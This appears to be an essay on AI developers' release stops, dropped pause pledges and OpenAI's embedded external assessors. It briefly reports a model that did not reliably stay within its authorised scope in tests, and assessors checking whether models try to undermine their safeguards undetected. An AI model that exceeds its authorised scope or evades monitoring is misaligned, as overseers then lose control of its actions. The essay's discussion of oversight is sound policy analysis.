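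OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example of a release stop in 2026, because the company gave up a finished product, not just training time.

OpenAI's public accounts attribute all these decisions to the company without identifying who made them. Under its framework, the chief executive or his designee would have made the final decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so the people who stopped the work probably also had the right to let it continue. The decisions show that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but not what would happen if a junior researcher or an adviser wanted to stop and the leaders did not.

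The board and its safety committee, which are outside the management chain, had the authority to delay the release. Nobody outside the company seems to have had an equivalent power. California's attorney general could sue, but a lawsuit would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week. Judging developers by the stops they announce is also unreliable, because if an employee asked for a pause and a manager refused, the public would probably never hear about it.

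### Is a promise to pause worth keeping?

Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a pause by Anthropic alone might achieve little, because if a less careful company carried on, the world would get equally dangerous models with worse safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a milder version of this idea. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

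Anthropic's new condition depends on how far ahead the company is, not on whether its own model is safe. An overseer can examine the test results, but she cannot easily know the size of the company's lead, and the executives who have a view on it are the ones who want to launch. If her right to stop lapses whenever the race is close, she will lack it when people are most tempted to cut corners.

Still, the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could remove it by rewriting its own policy. Developers have also paused without such a pledge. OpenAI did so in August and September, which it says hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Anthropic said it decided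 this independently of any safety incidents. The loss of the pledge matters mainly because it gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

A shared standard would address the problem of rivals more directly. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set threshold. They do not specify who would enforce this or what governments would do.

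The thresholds would also be hard to measure reliably. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and the company would decide for itself when it had reached a threshold.

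### Evaluators inside the building

Outside evaluators who work within a developer could check such claims. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised to match it. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four are research organisations or companies that study how AI models behave.

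| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards, and whether anyone would detect it | It can normally speak only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
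| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Assessors have substantial access, including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

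The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. His best objection is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. They do test some of its controls, but testing a monitor does not show whether anyone responds to its alerts.

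Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised much more. The three may not be neutral, because they are in a dispute with OpenAI, which had accused them of sharing information inappropriately, but they also know better than most people what an outsider would miss.

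Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not assess. This is especially useful because readers will at least know where the gaps are, and they could not have learned this from Knight Capital's certificates. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

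These assessors share the duty to monitor AI systems but have no right to stop them. Giving assessors a full veto would be risky because someone who has studied one training run may not know the consequences of a delay or whether another safeguard covers the problem. Developers would also probably admit fewer assessors if any of them could block a product.

A developer could instead let an assessor send a written objection directly to the board's safety committee, and hold the release until the committee answers. The directors would have perhaps a week to reply, so that the objection could not block the release indefinitely. If they chose to go ahead, the decision would be recorded under their names.
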